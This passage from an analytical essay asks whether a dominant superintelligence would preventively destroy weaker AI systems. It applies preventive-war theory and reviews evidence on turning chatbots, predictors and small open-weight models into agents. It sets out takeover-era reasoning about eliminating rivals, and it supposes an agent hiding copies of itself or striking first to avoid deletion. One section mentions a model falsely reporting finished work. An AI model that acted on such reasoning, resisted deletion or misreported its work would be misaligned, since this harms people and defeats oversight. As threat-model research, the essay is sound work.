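Goals with a limit on quantity are less reassuring. An AI that wanted exactly a million paperclips, and could make them with a tiny fraction of its resources, would lose little if a rival took half the galaxy, so L would shrink. But K would shrink too, because the AI could protect its paperclips by hunting down laptops with resources it had no other use for. The ratio between K and L may hardly change. A bounded goal would protect weak systems more reliably if the AI stopped caring about small improvements in its chances once they were good enough.

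A rival might also settle for less than everything. If it became strong enough to demand a tenth of the superintelligence's resources, and both sides preferred a deal to a fight, L would be about 0.1. This would raise the threshold tenfold, which is small compared with the uncertainty in p. The superintelligence would then risk having to give up a share of its resources rather than losing all of them, and political scientists have studied why a strong state might start a war to avoid such a deal.

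### The theory of preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its opponent to become stronger. Such wars are puzzling because fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared. If two equally matched states fight over some territory, and the war destroys 20% of its value, each ends up with 40% of the original value on average. Any peaceful division that gives each more than 40% is better for both.

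In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. They may have private information about their own strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. A rising state might sincerely promise to keep its demands modest in exchange for peace, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and nobody can hold it to the promise. The declining state knows this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

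In Fearon's model, the rising state's chance of winning a war increases from p1 to p2 after the first period. The declining state has a cost of war c and a discount factor δ, a number just below 1 if it is patient. It attacks when

*δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²*.

If a state is patient, the right-hand side is very small, so the state will attack over a slight decline. Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect its opponent ever to do so, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. Similarly, a superintelligence might destroy a potential rival that would never start a war, if the rival's strength alone would one day force the superintelligence to give something up.

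*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) treats the damage from war as a fraction *d* of everything at stake. If a rising state's chance of winning increases by D, a very patient opponent attacks when D(1 − d) > d. With d at 10^-12, the opponent attacks over any increase greater than about a trillionth, which is the unguarded threshold in the worked example. Powell's rule describes a contest for a divisible prize, but it closely resembles K/L when one side starts with nearly all the power and can destroy the other with almost no damage.

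Powell shows that several apparently different causes of war share this structure. Fighting breaks out when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting. A slower shift leaves time for a series of small concessions. A fight between a superintelligence and a model running on a laptop would destroy so little that the surplus is tiny, and even a small shift in power could exceed it.

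Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring an opponent takes soldiers and weapons every year, and a state may prefer to fight once and stop paying for them. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best available moment. He apparently believed that deterrence would work but worried about how long it would have to last.

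The strongest argument for destroying weak systems, even when guarding them takes little effort, is that guarding has to continue while destruction mostly happens once. If each year of guarding took a billionth of the effort of destroying the system, the two would take equal effort after a billion years. But destruction would end the effort only if nobody remained who could build a replacement. If people or capable agents survived, the superintelligence would have to keep watching them anyway. Laptops also wear out within a decade or two, so a superintelligence that only prevented copying could wait for much of the hardware to fail.

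### Striking without being sure

In Fearon's model, both sides can see the shift in power coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment, which a state may be able to hide. When the investment is perfectly transparent, its model predicts peace, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing. When the investment can be hidden, the state may be tempted to build its new strength in secret and reveal it only once it is in place, and its opponent may attack without conclusive evidence of any investment.

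Weak AI systems fit this account better than the older one, in which states grow at different rates, because a chatbot becomes a rival only if somebody invests in converting it. If that takes a large data centre, the superintelligence can see the attempt and the builders know it, so the threat of attack alone may be enough to stop them. If a small group could do it on hidden machines, the superintelligence would have reason to destroy the model in advance, even without evidence that anyone was trying. Deterrence could work on people and perhaps on an AI agent, but not on a chess engine, which can't respond to threats.

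Uncertainty doesn't always favour striking early. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), one state watches another's nuclear programme imperfectly and, if they have reached no deal, waits to attack until success seems imminent. Most programmes take time, and an attack that can wait may turn out to be unnecessary. A superintelligence could follow the same policy with every system whose conversion took longer than its own response. The policy has risks, including surprise breakthroughs and mistaken attacks. Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation, but that finding concerns states that bargain with each other and may not apply to an opponent that can stop any attempt it detects.

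*Hedging for Better Bets*, a later paper on power shifts, shows how a declining state might avoid preventive war through limited containment. Containing the rising state a little makes false displays of friendship less attractive and genuine ones easier to believe. The argument depends on uncertainty about the rising state's aims, and preventive war remains rational when the two sides' goals are known to be incompatible. A misaligned superintelligence might well know that a rival would want something different. It would then have no reason to wait for friendly signals, and containment could work only by preventing the rival's rise.

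Scholars dispute how well these models explain real wars. Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. Spaniel objected that imperfect information could not account for the invasion, because Saddam Hussein had taken credible steps to reopen negotiations shortly before the fighting. The models are better evidence about which conditions make a preventive attack rational than about how often one will happen.

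### Goldstein's application to AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this theory to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. In Goldstein's account, humanity is the declining side. People would have trouble estimating their chances because benchmark scores do not translate into odds of military victory, and the two sides might interpret the same evidence differently. The two sides would also lack many of the conventions that limit human wars, since AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return.

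Goldstein expects power to shift mainly because training with more data and computing power brings predictable gains, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems can improve themselves. Sudden gains are especially dangerous because they leave no time for gradual bargaining. Some bargains would themselves shift power. Humanity would lose a little power by allowing AIs to improve themselves slightly, and AIs would lose some by accepting an off-switch.

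For leftover AI systems the roles are reversed, because the superintelligence is the established power and the weak system is the one that might rise. But the superintelligence would probably be improving too. A preventive war makes sense only if the weaker side is expected to narrow the gap, and Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy's observation that the motive is much weaker when the challenger is unlikely to overtake the leader. If the superintelligence's lead keeps growing, it is always better off fighting later. The motive could return if the superintelligence reached some physical limit on intelligence or weapons, because slower systems might then catch up.

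Goldstein also notes that strategic models of conflict do not apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses very little by fighting when the difference in power is extreme. In the inequality, K approaches zero. The stronger side still need not destroy everything. People leave most anthills alone because ants have practically no chance of becoming rivals, so p is also close to zero and even a small effort to destroy them would be wasted. The chess engine is in much the same position. A near-frontier agent is also weak compared with a superintelligence, which makes it easy to destroy but not harmless.

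### When the stronger side can inspect or rewrite the weaker

A superintelligence that holds a model's weights might be able to change what the model will want in the future, which governments cannot do to each other. This would remove much of the commitment problem, because the superintelligence wouldn't need a believable promise from the model if it could check what the model will do or take away the abilities it is worried about.

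Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) considers similar methods for AIs that bargain with each other. Its examples include tools for reading a model's inner workings to verify a commitment, and further training that gives an AI a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from its original one. Fearon noted a cruder equivalent among states, where a rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up the sources of its new strength. European states that gained territory, for example, sometimes allowed others to make compensating gains. A superintelligence could impose such a transfer without the other AI's consent.

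However, a superintelligence should never use more resources to inspect a system than to destroy it. The reasoning is the same as in Richardson's model, where a perfect forecast lets someone pay for protection only when bad weather is coming. The forecast can save at most the cost of protecting every time. When deletion takes a trillionth of the superintelligence's resources, a careful study of the system's mind would have to take even less. Inspection makes more sense for a widely copied model, because destroying the whole class is a large job and one study covers every identical copy.

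If destroying an agent is easy, rewriting it has to be very reliable to be the better choice. Suppose the agent's conversion chance is 10^-2 and rewriting leaves a fraction *r* of it. With K at 10^-12, rewriting beats destruction only if *r* is below 10^-10, even if rewriting takes no effort. If the agent is so useful that losing it would raise K to 10^-3, *r* need only be below 0.1. The ability to rewrite would therefore be most likely to save systems that the superintelligence had some reason to keep.

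Most of the commitment problem remains for open-weight models, because rewriting one copy leaves the others unchanged and the people who hold those copies might retrain them. The holders could promise not to build a rival, but the superintelligence would have the same reason to doubt that promise as Fearon's declining state has, unless it could also inspect or control the holders.

An agent that is already running may expect the superintelligence to delete or rewrite it, and therefore hide copies of itself or attack first. The superintelligence could promise to leave the agent alone, but nobody could enforce that, and its ability to read the agent's mind would not make the promise more credible. If the agent could do no serious damage, the superintelligence might not care. Otherwise, the risk of provoking the agent would raise K, and the superintelligence would have some reason to wait until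 it could disable every copy at once.

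## Engineering evidence on turning narrow tools and non-agentic models into agents

In the worked example, the non-agentic model had one ten-thousandth of the near-frontier agent's conversion chance, and the chess engine's was far smaller. Those guesses depend on the assumption that being "only a tool" protects a system. Companies and universities have tested part of that assumption by spending several years turning models that answer questions into agents.

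### The dispute over tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised the institute now called MIRI for ignoring the difference between tools and agents. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some result. A tool then shows the calculation to its user, while an agent carries out the action. He thought that nearly all software, including the chess engine Rybka, could run as a tool, and that a general AI probably could too.

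Karnofsky was arguing about safety, but his description also shows how little may separate a tool from an agent. A programmer who can replace "execute" with "display" can usually change it back. Karnofsky noted that Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could run as either. He also accepted that somebody might launch an agent to gain power quickly, and thought the right response was security against such people.

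Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is much harder to turn into safe software than it sounds. The only justification the chess computer Deep Blue could produce for a move was a search tree with billions of branches. A general planner would therefore have to select what to show people, and a poor selection rule could favour misleading explanations. He also pointed out that a lot of software acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place their own orders, because waiting for a person would take too long or add too little. He also said that a planning tool and an agent would look much more alike on the inside than on the outside, which is his most relevant point about converting one into the other.

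The online writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that, in general, waiting for human approval limits how much a faster program can speed up a process. If approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, the human players at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including misclicks.

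Gwern's second argument is that acting improves learning. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and when to consult a database. It can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. But Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Language models largely avoid that problem because they get most of their general knowledge from predicting fixed text, as a tool might, and developers add agency afterwards. Anyone converting such a model into an agent therefore starts with most of the work done.

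A tool's own advice could also lead someone to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a person asking a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they control. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and that companies build agents because customers want them. Those customers might be gone after a takeover, but people trying to resist a superintelligence would have an even stronger reason to want a system that could act without waiting for them.

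### Wrapping a model in a loop

The quickest way to turn a general model into an agent is to add scaffolding without changing its weights. A wrapper program runs each command in the model's replies and feeds the result back to the model.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) measured what such a loop achieves by itself. The loop let Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with 72 billion weights, run commands, search and edit files, and submit its work. This immediately made the model an agent, though an unreliable one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests for the repairs, it fixed 11.4% of the bugs, and with ten attempts at each bug it fixed 31.0% at least once. Its main problem was failing to follow format instructions. It put several commands into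 one reply when the program accepted only one, or failed to mark a command so that the program could find it.

AI systems now have the skill to write a good wrapper, so serviceable ones are no longer scarce. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six hours to build one from scratch, without internet access. They then tested each wrapper on five programming tasks with three different models inside. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 built one that scored 0.468, against 0.438 for Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial product, and the model fees came to about $85. The lead depended on a single extra bug fix, so the two were roughly level. The comparison doesn't measure how much a model gains from having a wrapper at all.

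A wrapper can still work much better with one model than with another. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol built a wrapper that scored 0.435 with one Chinese model and 0.072 with another, mainly because the wrapper accepted the second model's false reports that it had finished. A person with a stolen chatbot might need several tries to turn it into a competent agent.

Wrappers can also organise much longer jobs. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a research agent, built from existing models, that takes research from an idea to a finished paper. One paper the agent wrote passed peer review in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

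### Training a model to act

Golubev and colleagues then trained the same model on bugs outside the benchmark. They ran it ten times on each of several thousand tasks and trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. Next, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model made ten attempts at each task and a program rewarded repairs that passed the tests and penalized taking too many steps. This training made the model more likely to repeat the choices from its more successful attempts. After more than 100 rounds, its benchmark score had more than tripled.

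| Stage | Bugs fixed in one attempt | Bugs fixed in at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Loop only | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After imitating its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After a second stage with longer attempts | 39.0% | 58.4% |

The work used 16 machines with eight Nvidia H200 processors each, and no stronger model as a teacher. The trained model scored only a little higher with one attempt than the untrained model did with ten. Much of the training may therefore have made the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, although its ten-attempt score also nearly doubled. The gains carried over to a set of newer bugs not included in the training, where the score rose from 14.5% to 35.0%.

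Such training doesn't always work so well. Among the similar projects that Golubev and colleagues list, one raised a 14-billion-weight model's score only from 18.0% to 21.6%, while another raised a 32-billion-weight model's score from 6.4% to 38.0% with help from a stronger teacher. A better general model may hardly need the training. DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open-weight model that had not been through Golubev and colleagues' training, fixed 39.6% of the bugs when run in their loop.

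Even a model without chat training can become a capable agent. *SWE-Master* (2026) compares coding agents from several teams, including two made from Qwen "base" models, which have been trained to predict text but not to hold a conversation. After further training on examples, without reinforcement learning, the agent with 32 billion weights fixed 56.1% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and the one with 72 billion fixed 58.5%.

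Zhou and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could do the training themselves. They started with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion weights that could already act in a loop and solved 38.4% of the test tasks. An expert-built training recipe raised its score to 53.9% in 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 processors. With the same hardware and time, Opus 5.5 raised it to 53.3% and GPT-6.1 Sol to 53.0%, for model fees of about $62 and $11. Of the eight runs by agents based on open-weight models, seven produced gains too small to distinguish from noise, and one damaged the model.

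GLM-4.7-Flash was already an agent to some degree, so that experiment measured improvement in an existing agent rather than the conversion of a non-agentic model into one. The result still matters for a superintelligence deciding which systems to leave in place, because removing every human engineer would not make the remaining chatbots safe if a capable agent survived with access to some processors.

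All of these training results come from software tasks that can be checked automatically. Golubev and colleagues point out that even on these tasks, a single reward at the end of a long attempt makes it hard to tell which steps helped. Training an agent to run a factory would be harder, and training one to hide from a superintelligence would be harder still, because it might not get another attempt after failing.

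### A predictor designed to stay a predictor

Some researchers want to build highly capable AI that never becomes an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, which is unrelated to the AI Scientist above. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning what a system can do in the world. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

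Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop a formal safety argument for the design. Training would separate facts from records of what people have said, so that the system could learn that someone wanted power without imitating the wish. It would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

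*P(dangerous) ≤ C × R*.

Among the predictors that training might start from, some share at each level of fit to the training objective is dangerous, and R is the largest such share. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply it. If R were one in a million and C were ten, the chance would be at most one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C should be small because nothing in training rewards those answers. These arguments concern a design that is still incomplete. For example, the 2026 paper sets requirements for separating facts from statements but does not supply a finished method.

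If the argument succeeds, the predictor won't become a rival by developing and pursuing aims of its own, but people could still turn it into one. Bengio and colleagues warned in their 2025 proposal that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. The user would repeatedly ask what an agent should do to achieve some goal, have a program carry out the answers and feed the resulting observations back in. The same loop can turn a chatbot into an agent. The guarantees in the 2026 paper don't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of such agents.

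A very accurate predictor might even be easier to convert than a chatbot. Someone could use another program to suggest a thousand possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each is to achieve a goal, and execute the most promising one. That would satisfy the first half of Karnofsky's description, and the second half would take a few lines of code.

Bengio and colleagues responded in 2025 by proposing another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would block any question or answer with too high an estimated chance of harm. They added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international agreements. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, also expects Scientist AI to supervise agents, and *AI Safety* (2026) describes it checking an agent's proposal to install a software patch. Such a guardrail works only while the operator keeps it on, so it offers little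 protection if the operator has the weights and is the person attempting the conversion. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the proposal fails to think through the consequences of success. A dominant superintelligence might have a similar concern, since its opponents would find a successful Scientist AI unusually valuable to steal.

### Why narrow tools are different

Neither a wrapper nor reinforcement learning can turn a chess engine into a general agent. A wrapper could connect it to a website, but its only outputs are chess moves, so it could not request a file or write code. Reinforcement learning would only improve its chess. To make it general, engineers would have to replace its inputs, its outputs and nearly everything it had learned, which amounts to building a new system. The same is true of a protein-structure predictor, and nobody knows an easy way to convert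 either one.

Goal-directedness is a poor guide to how easily a system can be turned into an agent. Like MIRI, Bengio and colleagues count a chess-playing AI as goal-directed, but not a model trained only to predict human text. Yet the text predictor is much easier to turn into something that can pursue goals in the wider world, because of its breadth.

Some tools that seem narrow are general models restricted to one job. A language model trained to answer only tax questions, for example, might keep many of its other abilities, and someone with the weights could try to recover them. A superintelligence would therefore want to know how a narrow tool was made narrow.

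A narrow tool can also contribute to a rival without changing. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very broad capability could come from a large collection of AI services that each do a limited task, including developing new services, without any one of them being a general agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that tools are probably key components of controllable general AI, and that anyone who had such an AI could easily use the same methods to build misaligned agents. It also quotes a post Drexler wrote after his 2019 report, in which he takes for granted that concerns about agents are important.

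If Drexler is right, a superintelligence might face a potential rival made entirely of parts that look harmless. The services that design new AI systems, and whatever coordinates the parts, would matter much more than a chess engine.

Research laboratories already combine systems in this way. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe reasoning systems coupled to automated laboratories. The combined system proposes a hypothesis, designs and runs an experiment, interprets the results and begins again. In such a loop, the reasoning system could consult a protein predictor before deciding which molecule to make, which would save time and laboratory work.

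Narrow tools can also supply training data. The reward in Golubev and colleagues' experiment came from ordinary software tests, so even a simple program can help train an agent if it judges success reliably. A protein predictor could similarly score an agent's designs, though its mistakes would become part of the training. A chess engine can generate endless games, but practicing chess is an indirect way to learn how to acquire computers. People resisting a superintelligence would probably find AlphaChip more useful than either tool.

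### What this means for the order of the systems

The chance that a non-agentic general model becomes a rival agent is the product of three probabilities: that someone obtains the model and tries to convert it, that the attempt produces a working agent, and that the agent becomes a rival. The engineering studies mostly concern the second probability, and their results put it close to 1 for capable models doing software work.

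The worked example has a ten-thousandfold gap between the non-agentic model and the agent. If the two had the same underlying ability, almost all of that gap would have to come from the first probability, so the chance that anybody would try could be only about one in 10,000. That might be reasonable for a chatbot in a sealed data centre on an empty planet, but it would be far too low if people or other agents survived and could copy the weights. A superintelligence would therefore have more reason to sort general models by how capable they are and who can reach them than by whether they are currently acting.

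The second probability is close to zero for a chess engine or protein predictor. This supports ranking narrow tools below non-agentic models as candidates for conversion into agents. Tools for AI research and chip design are partial exceptions because they could contribute to other systems.

There is much less evidence about the third probability. An agent's score on fixing software bugs is almost no guide to its chances against a superintelligence. *Singularity-Bench* is more relevant, because its six tasks cover much of the work of building a new AI agent. Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat the human-built solution on every task, while the ten other agents averaged 60% of the human standard. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that serious self-improvement would need far more time and computing power than their tasks allowed. The largest task used 16 processors. The agents also worked on hardware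 provided for them, and nobody tried to stop them.

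## Measurements of how far small open-weight models can be improved or scaled

In the worked example, the small open-weight model had a conversion chance of 10^-5, ten times the non-agentic model's, because anyone can alter it and it can't be recalled once released. Whether that guess is reasonable depends on how far an owner with ordinary hardware could improve or scale the model. Researchers have measured many of the steps involved, but only with models far short of superintelligence.

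### What an owner can do with the weights

Memory limits how large a model an owner can run or train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in 2025 that a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that sold for under $2,500, could run a model of about 40 billion weights if each weight were compressed to roughly half a byte. Training a model takes more memory than running it, but owners can avoid much of the extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones.

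*Fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on examples chosen for a particular purpose, can work with very few examples. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made s1-32B by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions. In Epoch AI's data, the ordinary chat version of the Qwen model scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, and s1-32B scored 59.6%. A thousand examples can't teach much science, so the model probably knew most of it already and learned to reason at greater length.

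Distillation can improve a small model further if a stronger model is available as the teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares several Qwen2.5 models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on outputs from its reasoning model R1.

| Model | Weights active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
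| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's skill on MATH, but on GPQA it scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student could match the broad abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size. Some of the scores are also doubtful. Epoch AI's consumer-hardware data, which uses outside tests in preference to developers' own, lists the 14-billion-weight model at 48% on GPQA.

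This kind of distillation takes about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the teacher's output. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the 32-billion-weight student needs about 8 × 10^20 operations. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same six-operation approximation. A machine with eight data-centre processors, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish in under three days.

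*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights scored 86% on AIME, slightly more than a 235-billion-weight model whose training took nearly 60,000 times as much computation. That ratio almost certainly leaves out the training that produced the original 8-billion-weight model and its teacher. But someone who already has the small model and the teacher's outputs only needs to do the distillation.

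A dominant superintelligence would presumably not let people train smaller models on its outputs. The best model left to distil from might be the near-frontier agent, so destroying that agent would also limit what people could distil into laptop models, unless they had saved the agent's outputs.

An owner can also leave the weights alone and spend more computation on each answer. Golubev and colleagues' chat model fixed nearly three times as many software bugs when it had ten attempts at each, but this requires ten times the computation and a way to recognise the successful attempt. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a developer can make a model ten times cheaper to run by spending ten to a hundred times more on training it. Conversely, ten times more computation per answer might make up for a good deal of missing training. Longer reasoning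 also takes memory. Epoch AI's 40-billion-weight limit assumes a working text of 8,000 tokens, and if that grew to 20,000, the same card would have room for only about 25 billion weights.

Enlarging a model is much harder on ordinary hardware. An owner might duplicate some of its layers and then continue training so that the copies learn something new. Expanding a 24-billion-weight model tenfold and then training it on another trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. A gaming card sustaining 10^14 operations a second would need about 450 years, and it wouldn't have enough memory to hold the model. A data centre with five thousand such cards could finish in about a month if the cards could exchange data fast enough.

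Finally, a small model can help write code and training data for a successor. Good synthetic data can save a lot of work. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3, whose training process included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Small models are probably less useful for engineering, since even the open-weight agents in Zhou and colleagues' training experiment achieved no clear improvement.

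### How quickly small models gain ability

Xiao and colleagues proposed the "densing law" to describe how much ability developers can fit into a model of a given size. They define a model's *capability density* as

*density = effective size ÷ actual size*,

where the effective size is the number of weights that a reference model would need to get the same scores. A 2-billion-weight model that performs like a 6-billion-weight reference model therefore has a density of 3.

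"Densing Law of LLMs" estimates a model's effective size, which is the number of weights a reference model would need to match its test scores. The study trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million weights and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to test questions. It fitted one curve from model size to prediction error and another from prediction error to test scores, using larger published models to help fit the second. Working backwards through both curves converts a model's score into an effective size, and dividing that by its actual size gives its density. Across 29 open models and five common tests, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral-7B, matched its performance with 35% as many weights.

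The journal version of November 2025 covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that pace, a model with 24 billion weights could match one with a trillion after about 19 months. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the tests and reference models they chose. They also found that compressing or distilling a large model usually produced one with a lower density than the original.

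Epoch AI measured the same trend more directly, by comparing the best models that fit on a gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. In August 2025, the small models trailed by 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 months on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 12.4 months in votes by users of a public comparison site. The longer lag in user votes fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the score of the best model a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 on a combined index in 24 months, although scores on such an index aren't proportional to ability.

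Small models have gained much less knowledge than skill. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, many about very obscure facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier research suggests that it can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, or 6 to 12 gigabytes for a model with 24 billion weights. Among 100 open models, scores at a given size rose by a statistically insignificant 0.13 percentage points a month, while the densing law predicts 1.29. Li's estimates of the sizes of individual closed models vary a lot with the scoring method, but the result for open models doesn't depend on those estimates. An owner can partly overcome the storage limit by giving the model a library to search.

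All these trends are across successive new models, most of them trained by companies with large clusters. A model already on a laptop doesn't improve unless its owner retrains or replaces it. If a superintelligence stopped everyone else from training large models, it would probably also end most of the progress in small ones.

### How fast the need for computation is falling

Better methods also reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study of 231 language models, which found that this requirement halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months) between 2012 and 2023, a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI later combined many tests into one capability index and estimated a sixfold annual fall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that reached the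 same ability with less computation. It found falls of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as "quite unreliable". *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Part of that drop came from better hardware and market competition, so prices are a less precise guide to improvements in the models themselves.

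Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computation behind the leading models grew almost 5,000-fold over its sample period, while shared improvements in method made that computation only 7.5 times more effective. Over the same period, the computation needed to reach modest ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The computation needed to match a level that others have already reached seems to fall much faster than the computation needed to go beyond it.

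Bengio and colleagues put the largest training runs above 10^26 operations, roughly 30,000 times the 3 × 10^21 or so that the gaming card above could do in a year. If the computation needed to train an equivalent model fell threefold a year, then by a rough calculation one card could train it within a year after a little over nine years of progress. At sixfold a year the wait would be about six years, and at sixtyfold about two and a half. *The Closing Window* warns that if a single consumer card could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling computation. A superintelligence that relied on watching data centres would have the same problem.

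Those dates are probably too early, because many improvements work best in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The first was the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Someone with one gaming card would gain much less from either change than the yearly averages suggest.

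Researchers with large clusters have little reason to look for methods that help only small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that people, or an AI trying to improve itself on fixed hardware, might find ever better ways to use small training runs if they could not expect to get more computation. A superintelligence that closed every data centre but let its opponents keep their gaming graphics cards would put them in that position.

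### The gap between open and closed models

The strongest open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than anything that fits on a laptop. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models. The lag is longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model for cybersecurity in October 2026, trailed by 6 to 7 months.

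How far open models trail the leading ones depends on the date, the test and the models compared. On Epoch AI's general index, open models were about three months behind in October 2025, and Epoch AI put their average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes open models catching up and then falling behind again when the leading companies release something better. On its combined score, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, but DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

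Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a model that trails the frontier, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack. A superintelligence would presumably patch its own software faster than Firefox users receive updates.

We can infer little from these figures about how far open models would be behind a superintelligence. A three-month lag means that an open model has reached the level the leading models reached three months earlier, so the size of the gap depends on how fast the leaders were improving at the time. If a superintelligence took control and then improved as much each week as the old frontier had in a year, open models that stood still would be more than 50 years behind after one year, measured at the old pace.

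The leaders also make it easier for others to follow. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how companies with less computation copy published ideas, hire researchers from the leaders and train on the leaders' outputs, but it expresses doubt that these methods can make up for having ten times less computation. A superintelligence would have no reason to publish papers or sell access to itself, and any employees it had would be unlikely to leave for a competitor. The gap between the leaders' models and today's public models is therefore better evidence of how well companies can copy each other than of how well anyone could catch up with a superintelligence.

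### How much deleting the weights would delay a builder

A model's weights are the stored result of past computation, so deleting them matters to the extent that a builder would struggle to repeat that computation.

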